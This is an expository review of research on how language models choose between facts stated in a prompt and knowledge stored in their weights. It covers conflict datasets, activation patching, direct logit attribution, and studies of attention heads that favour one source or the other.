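# How language models combine context with stored knowledge, and whether the two can be told apart

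## The two sources of an answer and the tools used to study them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes. When the model answers a question, it can draw on those weights or on the text that accompanies the question in the prompt, and it often uses both. The distinction matters in practice because many systems add retrieved documents to the prompt before the model answers. Engineers use this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, to give the model information that corrects or updates what it learned in training.

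Suppose the prompt says "The capital of France is London" and then asks for the capital of France. A model that answers "London" has followed the prompt, while one that answers "Paris" has used knowledge stored in its weights. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) use this example to illustrate their method in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They also point out that neither source is always the right one to follow. Someone who pastes in an opinion article and asks for its main argument wants an answer based on the article. If the same person then asks for criticisms of the argument, the model should draw on what it learned elsewhere.

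### What counts as each source

Stored knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights alone, with no supporting text in the prompt. Context knowledge is what it can answer only because the prompt contains the information. Most papers call these parametric knowledge ("parameters" means weights) and contextual knowledge.

Both definitions describe a test. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France with nothing else in the prompt, then Paris is part of its stored knowledge. Adding the false sentence to the prompt makes "London" available as a second answer. Minder and colleagues write a(q, ε) for the answer to a question q with an empty context ε, and a(q, c) for the answer that a context c supports. Here a(q, ε) is Paris and a(q, c) is London.

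Different models store different facts, so careful studies test each model separately. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first questioned six models without any context and, for each model, kept only the facts that model got right. For one type of biology question, this left 537 items for OpenAI's o1 and 1,090 for Llama 3.1-70B.

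The weights may also hold more than one answer. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, study models whose training text contradicted itself about the same person. Such a model can give different answers when the question is worded differently, so what counts as its stored answer depends partly on the wording.

The answer a model takes from context is harder to isolate than the one it takes from stored knowledge. An experimenter can remove the passage to see what the model answers from its weights alone, but the model needs those weights to process the passage, so any answer it gives with the passage present may mix the two sources. Researchers try to limit this by writing passages whose answer is obvious to any reader, or by adding an instruction such as "Only listen to the context".

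### Five ways the sources can relate

Cheng and colleagues sorted the possible relations into four types: supportive, complementary, conflicting and irrelevant. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, restated these in terms of the two answers above and the model's final answer, and added a fifth type, called suppressed.

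| Relation | Passage | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The capital of France is Paris. | What is the capital of France? | Both sources give Paris, and so does the model. |
| Complementary | Ana was born in France. | What is the capital of the country where Ana was born? | The passage supplies France, the weights supply its capital, and the model answers Paris. |
| Conflicting | The capital of France is London. | What is the capital of France? | The model gives London or Paris and rejects the other. |
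| Irrelevant | France grows a great deal of wheat. | What is the capital of France? | The passage offers no answer, and the model uses its weights. |
| Suppressed | The capital of France is Paris. | What is the capital of France? | Both sources give Paris, but the model answers Lyon. |

The scheme is useful but imperfect. The supportive and suppressed rows have identical inputs and differ only in the model's output, whereas an experimenter can set up a conflict before the model answers. Islam and colleagues define the irrelevant category as cases where the model ignores the passage and answers from its weights. This excludes cases where an irrelevant passage misleads the model, which Cheng and colleagues found can happen. For complementary cases, the formal definition makes the final answer the "union" of the two separate answers. This works only if "union" means combining the information,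 since joining the words "France" and "Paris" does not answer the question about Ana.

Cheng and colleagues use "suppression" for any case in which a model doesn't use its stored knowledge because some context is present. Islam and colleagues use it only for the case in the last row of the table, and the rest of this report uses "suppressed" in that narrower sense.

### The parts of a transformer

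Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, which many of the experiments use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each token position has its own residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. The value of the stream at one layer and one position is a hidden state. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, set out the update in a form equivalent to this:

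h(k, l) = h(k, l−1) + attention(k, l) + feedforward(k, l)

Here k is the position and l is the layer. The attention term brings in information from other positions. Several attention heads compute it in parallel, each with its own weights that determine which earlier positions it reads and what it copies from them. The feed-forward term comes from a block that works on one position at a time and transforms what the hidden state already contains.

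Attention is the only route by which "London" in the passage can reach the position where the answer will appear. "Paris" has to come from the weights, and earlier work traced much factual recall to feed-forward blocks. Drawing on that work, Minder and colleagues argue that the recall takes place largely at earlier positions, such as the word "France", and that attention heads then carry the result to the end of the prompt. On that account, both answers reach the last position through attention, so attention does not handle only the answer from the prompt.

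After the final layer, an unembedding matrix converts the hidden state at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total of all the results, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Paris" has a logit of 12 and "London" has a logit of 11, Paris is *e*, or about 2.7, times as probable. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is a sum of contributions from individual heads and blocks, apart from a rescaling step just before the unembedding. Researchers can therefore estimate how far a single head moved the model toward London and away from Paris.

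### Reading the layers and changing them

The logit lens shows a model's prediction before it is finished. It applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, as though that layer were the last, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For the France prompt, it might show that Paris scores highest in most layers and London overtakes it in the late ones.

Pham and colleagues used the lens to study contradictory facts stored in a model's weights. They trained GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two contradictory records. They trained a second copy on the same people with the contradictions removed. Under the lens, both models' next-word predictions became steadily more certain through the middle layers. The two models diverged only at about layer 40, where predictions kept growing more certain in the model trained without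 contradictions, while the other model began to spread probability over rival answers.

The lens can miss an answer that is present in the hidden state, because training fits the unembedding matrix to the final layer and earlier layers may hold information in a form that the matrix cannot decode. The lens can also show an answer that later layers do not use.

Activation patching addresses that second problem because it changes the computation. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and records an internal value, such as the output of the layer 14 attention heads at the last position. The experimenter then runs the model on a target prompt that differs from the source in one respect. During this run, the experimenter replaces the value at the same layer and position with the recorded one and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the output switches to the source's answer,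 the patched value carried something that affects the answer.

What the experiment reveals depends on how the two prompts differ. Minder and colleagues built three kinds of pair, which the France example illustrates:

- Both prompts contain the false sentence and the same question, but one says "Ignore the context" and the other "Only listen to the context". Patching between them locates where the instruction takes effect.
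- Both prompts say to ignore the context, but one asks about France and the other about Italy. Patching locates where the stored answer, Paris or Rome, enters the last position.
- Both prompts say to follow the context, but in one the false capital is London and in the other it is Rome. Patching locates where the context answer enters.

Patching can show that a component is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model has no other way of changing it. Minder and colleagues, for example, found several different sets of layers that achieved the same switch. Patching every layer simply reproduces the source run, so the informative result is how few layers are enough.

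A blunter intervention is to set a component's output to zero and see what the model loses. This is called knocking out or zero-ablating the component. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) do this to whole layers and single heads, and also multiply a head's output by a positive or negative factor. Making such changes while the model runs, to push its behaviour in a particular direction, is called steering.

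### Projection onto a direction

Patching a whole hidden state replaces thousands of numbers, most of which are probably unrelated to the choice between Paris and London. Several of the studies therefore look for a direction (a unit vector in the space of hidden states) and measure or change a hidden state only along it.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let the hidden state be h = (2, 1) and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The component of h along u is the dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Multiplying u by 2 gives the projection, (1.2, 1.6), which is the part of h that lies along u. Subtracting the projection from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this remainder with u is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the remainder is at right angles to u and has no component along it.

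In matrix form, P = uuᵀ is the projection matrix, which turns any vector into its part along u, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Every hidden state then splits exactly into two pieces:

h = (I − P)h + Ph

Ph is the part of the hidden state along the chosen direction, here (1.2, 1.6), and (I − P)h is the rest, here (0.8, −0.6). In a real model, the rest would include the topic, grammar and language of the prompt, among other things, spread over the remaining 4,095 dimensions.

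The split allows a much finer kind of patching. If another run of the model has the hidden state (−5, 0), its component along u is −3, so its part along u is −3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.8, −2.4). Replacing the original part, (1.2, 1.6), with this one and keeping the remainder gives (0.8, −0.6) + (−1.8, −2.4) = (−1, −3). The new hidden state matches the second run along u and the first run in every other respect. If this replacement alone changes the model's answer from London to Paris, the direction is involved in source selection.

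For two perpendicular directions, P is the sum of two such matrices. It projects the hidden state onto a plane, a subspace of rank 2, and the state has a separate component along each direction. Minder and colleagues learned a single direction from data, and Islam and colleagues learned a pair.

The equation holds for any unit vector, including one picked at random, so it cannot show that a direction represents "use the context" or anything else. Evidence for that has to come from how the researchers found the direction and from what happens to the answers when they change the component along it. The sign of u is also arbitrary, since u and −u describe the same line.

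### How researchers build conflicts

Most of these experiments need prompts in which the context contradicts the model's stored knowledge, and Monea and colleagues explain why. If a prompt contains a true description of Paris and the model places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, the answer could have come from the description, the weights or both. If the prompt places the tower in Rome instead, the answer "Rome" has to depend on the prompt.

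The older way to make a conflict is to swap an entity. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions paired with passages containing the answer, used software to find answers that were names, dates or numbers, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. The replacement can be another entity of the same type, one with a chosen level of popularity, or deliberate nonsense of the wrong type. Human graders judged the answer grammatical in 98% of the original passages, 84% of those with a same-type replacement from the same dataset, and 16% of those with a nonsense replacement.

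A bigger weakness than grammar is that the rest of the passage still fits the old answer. In one example, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven, and the passage goes on to describe her as keeper of the keys to the kingdom. This mismatch is a good reason to doubt the text, whether or not a model tends to rely on the knowledge stored in its weights.

The newer way is to have a language model write a fluent false passage. Li and colleagues show both kinds for the capital of France. Their short version is one sentence that makes Beijing the capital. The long version adds several lines describing Beijing as the heart of France and its centre of politics, arts and commerce, so the whole passage supports the same false answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that this difference in construction explains why some studies found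 that models keep to their stored knowledge and others found that they follow the context. If so, rates from the two kinds of dataset do not measure the same thing.

Both kinds of conflict dataset are artificial. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) compared constructed datasets with evidence retrieved for real fact-checking claims. Conflicts were rare in the retrieved text, and the constructed data exaggerated how often models reject their context. Conflict datasets are therefore a poor guide to how often these problems arise in use, though they may still be good for studying how a model chooses between the two sources.

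Four of them come up repeatedly:

- **NQ-Swap** applies the entity swap to Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with passages that answer them.
- **Fakepedia** consists of model-written paragraphs that support false facts, with a harder version in which the false answer follows only after two steps of reasoning. Monea and colleagues started from facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, so for any other model a conflict is likely but needs checking.
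- **ParaConflict** is the collection by Li and colleagues, which covers six kinds of fact, from capitals to company founders, each with no conflict, a one-sentence conflict and a paragraph-long one.
- **CounterFact**, which Meng and colleagues made in 2022 to test methods for rewriting facts in a model's weights, pairs true statements with false alternatives that later researchers have placed in prompts.

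## What models do when the context contradicts what they know

Early results from the two kinds of conflict dataset seemed to contradict each other. Models often kept the answer they had learned in training when given swapped names, but mostly abandoned it when given fluent passages. Both observations are correct, but neither describes how language models behave in general.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

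Longpre and colleagues worked with T5, a text-generating model that they trained to read one retrieved passage and answer a question. They kept only the questions it answered correctly with the original passage, then swapped the answer in the passage and asked again. Their main measure, the memorisation ratio, compares two of the possible outcomes:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

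If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substituted answer to 50 and something else to the remaining 30, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, although such answers were common in practice. When Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers, nearly half were invented rather than taken from the passage.

The ratio was 29.5% on questions from T5's own training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set, and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. Most of the resistance therefore involved answers the model had recently been trained on, so the result doesn't show that models ignore their context in general. On familiar questions, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% in the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% in the largest, with 11 billion.

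In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first asked each model questions without giving it a passage, and had it write out the background to each answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. The researchers discarded cases in which a passage did not support its intended answer, or in which the model changed its answer after reading its own background text.

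On PopQA, a collection of questions about entities in Wikipedia, the models nearly always gave the answer in the fluent false passages. When all the evidence was false, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2, which had the highest. When Xie and colleagues instead swapped names in the background texts, the same models tended to keep their stored answers. This comparison is stronger evidence than any comparison between papers, because only the kind of passage changed while the models and the question set stayed the same.

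Xie and colleagues also gave models one passage supporting each answer and reported a "strong confirmation bias" towards the stored one. Their evidence is mixed. A score above 50% indicates a bias towards the stored answer, but ChatGPT scored 43.0%. Llama2-7B scored 33.3% when the passage supporting its stored answer came first and 82.8% when it came second, so its choice depended far more on the order of the passages than on which answer it had stored. GPT-4 shows the bias more clearly, scoring between 60% and 63% in either order.

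### One attempt to reconcile the results

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies of conflicts between context and stored knowledge disagree because they examine three different situations. In the first, the model sees only a contradicting document, and the document's coherence matters most. In the second, the model's stored answer explicitly competes with the document, and how well the model has learned the fact matters most. In the third, the task determines which source the model should use.

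Several figures behind this argument need correcting. Jeripity Venkata says that models in the study by Longpre and colleagues ignored the document about 47% of the time "across seven models", but the study's main results contain no such average. The contrasting figure, that models followed fluent passages 96% of the time, matches ChatGPT's result on PopQA, but the rates across all eight models ranged from 84% to 98%. These rates come from a test with two false passages rather than one.

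Another supposed contradiction is between Xie and colleagues and a paper by Augenstein, but the reference for the Augenstein paper gives the identifier of Xie and colleagues' paper. A further comparison relies on memorisation falling below 3.6% when a model reads 50 to 100 passages. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, also report that memorisation remained at 2–15% after they altered every passage. The early studies do disagree, but the size of the disagreement is much less certain than the paper making these comparisons suggests.

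In newer, more informative experiments, Jeripity Venkata asked five large models 450 PopQA questions under several conditions. The table shows the share of answers that followed a false sentence in the context. The last column comes from a separate run of 100 questions.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | When told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
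| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time, so for most of them the instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study. Sun, Bai and Dredze point out in *Task Matters* that earlier work mostly used tasks in which the passage should override what the model knows.

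In the second condition, popularity made a clear difference for GPT-5.5. After giving its own answer, it switched to the false one for 94.6% of the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.0% of the most-viewed. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts.) Gemini's rates were nearly the same for both groups, at 96.0% and 94.5%.

This is reasonable evidence that the strength of stored knowledge matters, but the second regime is hard to interpret. Once a model has given its answer, that answer is part of the prompt, so a model that repeats it may be following the prompt rather than its stored knowledge. The false sentence also came with the warning "New source disagrees", which the first condition didn't include. When Jeripity Venkata instead reminded GPT-5.5 of its answer within a single message and left out the warning, the model accepted the false sentence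 98.2% of the time. The drop to 84.0% could be due to the separate turn, the warning or both.

The evidence for the claim about coherence in the first regime comes from the earlier papers, since Jeripity Venkata used only single assertive sentences. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) directly tested the influence of coherence, along with several other factors, in *Memory vs. Context?*.

### The same conflict in 31 models

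Fouilhé and colleagues set out to reproduce a 2023 study by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, which examined how models handle false statements about capitals and traced part of the behaviour to individual attention heads. The basic prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks "Q: What is the capital of Poland?" and ends with "A:". Pairing 218 countries with other countries' capitals gave 47,299 prompts. Fouilhé and colleagues added five more relations from ParaConflict: athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters, companies' founders, and countries' official languages.

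They ran these prompts on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. For most tests, they let the model write up to ten tokens and checked whether the output contained the stored answer or the false one. For others, they compared the probabilities of the two answers.

**Size.** Larger models generally gave the stored answer more often. The rank correlation between size and the rate of stored answers was +0.53 over all relations, where +1 would mean a larger model always had a higher rate. But the trend is far from smooth. On prompts about capitals, Pythia-2.8B favoured the false answer 29% of the time, and the much larger Pythia-12B did so 51% of the time.

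**Frequency.** Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found that models resist false statements about a country more strongly when that country appears often in training text. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated frequency from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia, and found a clear effect in 17 of the 31 models. Pythia-12B gave its stored answer for 10.9% of the rarest tenth of prompts and 74.5% of the most common tenth. The two largest Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed no effect.

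Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their frequency estimate may not match Qwen3's training data. A simpler possible explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the stored answer to at most 2.4% of prompts in any frequency group, so any trend would have been hard to see. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model without post-training gave stored answers 21–32% of the time and also showed no upward trend.

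**Post-training.** After learning to continue text, most models are trained further to follow instructions or reason through problems. Averaged over the six relations, this training lowered the rate of stored answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3. On questions about authors alone, it lowered the rate by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct.

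These comparisons used plain text without the formatting these models are trained to use in conversation, and the ten-token limit prevented the reasoning models from reasoning. The results show that post-training can shift behavior in either direction, but they are weaker evidence of how the finished products behave in ordinary use.

Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens increased the rate of false answers in all 31 models. The median increase was 19 percentage points, and in Qwen3-Base-8B the rate rose from 39% to 97%. This was the study's most consistent finding, and it supports the claim that models are more likely to repeat a falsehood when it is elaborated than when it is stated briefly.

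Coherence may not be the only reason, though. Fouilhé and colleagues also left the false sentence unchanged and inserted 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells between it and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the rate of context answers from 29% to 93%. When the same filler came before the false sentence, leaving that sentence right next to the question, the rate was only about 41%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model were simply copying what it had read most recently. In other model families, the filler often lowered the rate, by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and 38.8 in Ministral-3 Base 3B. A study that compares a short conflicting context with a long one therefore needs a filler condition to separate the effect of supporting evidence from that of extra text.

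The wording of a question can change whether a model favours its stored answer over a false statement in the context. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement fixed and tried five ways of asking for a country's capital. Under the standard question-and-answer wording, Qwen3-14B favoured the stored answer on 0.0% of prompts. When the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it did so on 95.0%. The abstract gives the largest change from wording as 80 points, but that figure seems to come from a test of the Pythia models alone. The 95-point figure is the right one to use because it covers all 31 models.

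The swing may be so large because the wordings suggest different tasks. A question after a statement resembles a reading exercise, while "Of course" suggests common knowledge, or perhaps a correction of what came before. If so, the wording works like a weaker version of Jeripity Venkata's explicit instructions. The wording affected GPT-2 models much less, with swings of 6.6 to 16.4 points.

### When following the context means not knowing

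Most of these rates are confounded by whether the model had learned the fact in the first place. A model that never learned a fact has little stored knowledge that contradicts a false statement about it, so the model will appear to favor the context over what it knows.

Suppose a small model has learned 10 of 100 facts and a large one has learned 80. Both follow the context for every fact they haven't learned and for half of those they have. The small model follows it on 90 + 5 = 95 questions and the large one on 20 + 40 = 60. The large model appears much more resistant to context, although both follow it equally often on facts they have learned.

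Fouilhé and colleagues checked whether the models knew the facts by asking them to complete each one with no false statement present. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly, so their low rate of stored answers on that relation is not evidence that they preferred the context. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters usually recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, so the test is much fairer for those relations.

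The correlation between model size and resistance to contradictory context is +0.81 for both authors and company founders, which small models know very little about. It falls to +0.48 for capitals and +0.43 for languages, where most models know the answers. Some of the apparent growth in resistance is probably growth in knowledge, but resistance still rises with size where recall is high.

Another check is to negate the false statement. Pythia-160M favoured the wrong city over the true capital on 96% of prompts when the prompt said that city was the capital, and on 97% when the prompt said it was *not*. The model was therefore more likely copying the city name than using the statement's meaning. In Pythia-12B, negation cut the rate from 51% to 9%.

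The problem also affects Jeripity Venkata's results. Without any document, the five models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly. In the single-message version of the second condition, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Recording each model's own answer first, as Xie and colleagues did, helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can partly know an answer it fails to produce. Even models that could not produce an author's name usually gave it a higher probability than a random alternative.

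### Changing and disputed facts

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that context was less persuasive about facts that change than about static ones. One might expect the opposite, since training would have exposed a model to several answers for a changing fact. The study compared static facts with temporal ones, which change over time, and disputable ones, which depend on the viewpoint. It classified them by the number of edits to a fact in Wikidata, a public database, and by signs of repeated reversals in Wikipedia's edit history.

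Llama-2-7B adopted the answer given in a passage in 78.4% of cases for static facts, 61.0% for temporal facts and 63.8% for disputable ones. Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B also changed their answers most often for static facts. For temporal facts, the number of edits predicted resistance to changing an answer better than popularity did. Augenstein, whose group carried out the study, concludes that the facts most in need of updating are the hardest to update by adding text to the prompt.

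Marjanović and colleagues attribute this to conflicting answers within the weights. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They also sampled a model's answers repeatedly and measured how widely they varied in meaning. This spread should reflect such conflict, but it had almost no correlation with persuasion. Their regression explained only about 14% of the variation. The three models answered just 7–13% of the static and temporal questions correctly without a passage, and half of the passages for these questions were unaltered, so in many cases of "persuasion" the passage probably supplied a fact the model lacked.

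Jeripity Venkata found no effect of edit counts on PopQA, where only popularity was a useful predictor. That comparison counted edits to everything about a person or work, not just to the fact in question, and most PopQA facts, such as who directed a film, never change. Both results may be right for the kinds of fact they cover.

### Where the preference comes from

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find where these habits come from. They invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study, and varied how the training documents presented them. They tested whether an eight-layer transformer could recall facts about these people and use facts about new people from its context, and which source it followed when the two conflicted.

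When each document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to use context. Kim and colleagues then put two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people into every document, in shuffled order. The first mention of a fact required recall, but the model could predict the second mention from the first. It learned to use context first and to recall facts later. When the two conflicted, it always followed the context, even for facts it had learned well.

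When 1% of the values in the earlier paragraphs were wrong, copying from the context became slightly unreliable, and as recall improved, the model came to use its stored answers instead. But it also began to lose the ability to use context about new people, and its accuracy on that task ended at 31.5%. Making some people appear much more often than others raised that accuracy to 84.0%, because the model still had to use the context for the rare people. The resulting model tended to use stored knowledge for the most frequent people and context for the rarest, similar to the frequency effect in large models. Uneven frequency without any errors did not produce this pattern.

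The experiment suggests that a model might behave this way because training rewards relying on whichever source has been the better predictor. This fits an older result from Longpre and colleagues, who found that T5 ignored passages more often if it had trained on poorly matched ones. They also found that adding passages with swapped answers to its training cut the memorisation ratio on familiar questions from over 27% to under 3%.

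Evidence from real pretraining is less direct, since nobody has varied these properties separately at full scale. Kim and colleagues found a similar sequence in saved versions of Pythia, which at first relied more on context and later shifted towards stored knowledge, most strongly in the larger models.

They also found that instruction tuning reversed the preference. The rate of stored answers fell from 86.8% to 18.3% in Pythia-6.9B and from 55.1% to 21.4% in Olmo-7B. But Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, observed that reliance on context rises early in instruction tuning and then gradually declines. Together with the opposite shifts in Qwen3 and Ministral-3, this suggests that the effect depends on the tuning data and the duration of tuning. Kim and colleagues shifted their small models' preference in either direction by changing only how often the context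 was wrong in a short second round of training.

### What a conflict rate measures

It is difficult to summarise with one number how often a model gives its stored answer when the context contradicts it, because the rate can vary widely between tests. Before instruction tuning, Pythia-6.9B gave the stored answer 86.8% of the time in the test by Kim and colleagues. On the capital prompts of Fouilhé and colleagues, it did so about a third of the time.

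A conflict rate depends on the question wording, the type of passage and the set of facts as well as the model. Changing any one of these can reverse the result, so neither label describes a fixed trait of the model. Models can still be compared, but this requires several wordings, more than one dataset and a separate check of what each model knows. Comparisons should also report the answers that match neither source, which the memorisation ratio leaves out.

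An explanation of what happens inside the model may also hold for only one prompt wording. Given the same false sentence, Qwen3-14B can answer with either the capital in that sentence or the one it learned in training, depending on how the prompt asks for it. Researchers therefore need to test whether the same components or directions still control the answer when the wording changes.

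## The view that many components compete

Every attention head and feed-forward block in a transformer adds to the residual stream. If some raise the logit of Paris and others raise that of London, the totals determine the answer, and no component needs to compare the context with stored knowledge. This would explain why a change of wording can reverse the answer, since it changes what many components add.

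If many components compete to determine a model's answer, removing one should not reliably change that answer, because others push toward the same answer and each component's importance varies from prompt to prompt. The combined effect of several interventions should also differ from the sum of their separate effects, because later components compute their outputs from the outputs of earlier ones.

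### Measuring how far a component pushes the answer

A token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Applying the same calculation to one component's output is called direct logit attribution:

contribution = output · (u_Paris − u_London)

Here u_Paris and u_London are the unembedding vectors of the two candidate answers. A positive contribution favours Paris and a negative one favours London.

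Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, with u_Paris = (2, 1) and u_London = (1, 3). The difference is (1, −2). If four components write to the last position, the calculation looks like this:

| Component | Output | Change in Paris logit | Change in London logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 0.5) | +6.5 | +4.5 | +2 |
| Head B | (0.5, 1.5) | +2.5 | +5 | −2.5 |
| Head C | (−1, −1) | −3 | −4 | +1 |
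| Feed-forward block | (0.5, 0) | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 7 | 6 | +1 |

Paris wins by one logit. Head C lowers the logits of both cities, and favours Paris only because it lowers London's more. Someone who looked only at the last column might wrongly conclude that Head C retrieves the stored answer.

The method is "direct" because it counts only what a component adds to the final total. By this arithmetic, removing Head B should leave Paris ahead by 3.5. But the feed-forward block's output may depend partly on Head B's, in which case the real lead would be different. Attribution can therefore suggest which components matter, but researchers have to change those components to see what happens to the answer.

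### Memory heads and in-context heads

Early evidence suggested that one head might matter far more than the rest. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) applied direct logit attribution to the false-capital prompts that Fouilhé and colleagues later ran on 31 models. They studied the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B, using 100 prompts where the model gave the stored capital and 100 where it gave the false one. They found "memory heads", which consistently favoured the stored capital, and "in-context heads", which consistently favoured the false one.

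They then multiplied the outputs of the strongest candidates by various factors. The best result came from multiplying the output of head 7 in layer 15 by −0.7. Over all 62,992 prompts, this raised the share of false capitals from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of stored capitals from 43% to 4%. The change also removed the frequency effect, so the model followed the prompt about equally often for common and rare countries.

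Such a large effect from one head in 384 is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that many components contribute to the answer. A negative factor reverses a head's output instead of just removing it, so a head that normally makes Warsaw more likely now makes it less likely. Increasing the share of stored capitals was also much harder. Neither strengthening the memory head nor reversing the in-context head raised it by more than about seven points.

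Further tests by Yu and colleagues suggest that the head has little to do with memory in general. The tokens its weights promote most strongly are mostly geographical. On CounterFact, which covers many other kinds of fact, the same intervention lowered the shares of both stored and context answers and raised the share that matched neither. Yu and colleagues also found another memory head that gave similar results on capitals, although the tokens it promoted had no clear theme.

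### Stored answers that win by suppression

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of facts in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and in Pythia-6.9B. Their prompts state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer on 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

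Attribution showed almost no competition in the first five layers of GPT-2 small. In later layers, attention blocks contributed more than feed-forward blocks to the false answer's lead, and most of the attention contribution came from a few heads. For example, two heads accounted for 75% of the push towards the false answer in layer 7, and another two accounted for 65% in layer 9.

Two of the heads that favoured the true answer, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, supplied about 70% of the network's total effect against the false answer. Both are in the last two layers, and both attend to the false answer in the prompt and lower its logit, like Head C in the example. Removing them cut the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised that share to 50%, and a similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

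So a model can return to its stored answer because a few heads suppress the competing one, even if those heads store no facts about iPhones. A head's effect on the final choice does not show whether the head draws on the context or on stored knowledge.

Ortu and colleagues list another head in GPT-2 small, L10H0, among those that most strongly promote the false answer. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the same head's role in ordinary recall of capitals, where it moves the country's name to the last position. The head cannot turn a country into its capital, and it is also active in tasks that depend entirely on the prompt. It could be doing the same thing when it promotes the false answer as when it helps recall a capital, copying whatever it attends to. Whether that helps stored knowledge or the context would then depend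 on the prompt.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and found that the same heads were involved, but had to correct the data first. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model could complete correctly by itself, but GPT-2 small's top prediction was right for only 5,179 of its 10,000. More than half of those 10,000 also concerned vehicles or electronics, where the product's name usually begins with the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007".

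After the two heads were changed, the true answer won most often in those categories and in internet and telecoms, but the false answer still usually won in every other category. On the corrected data, strengthening the two heads raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. Rewording the prompt instead, by turning the repeated sentence into a question, had about the same effect, raising the share to 50%.

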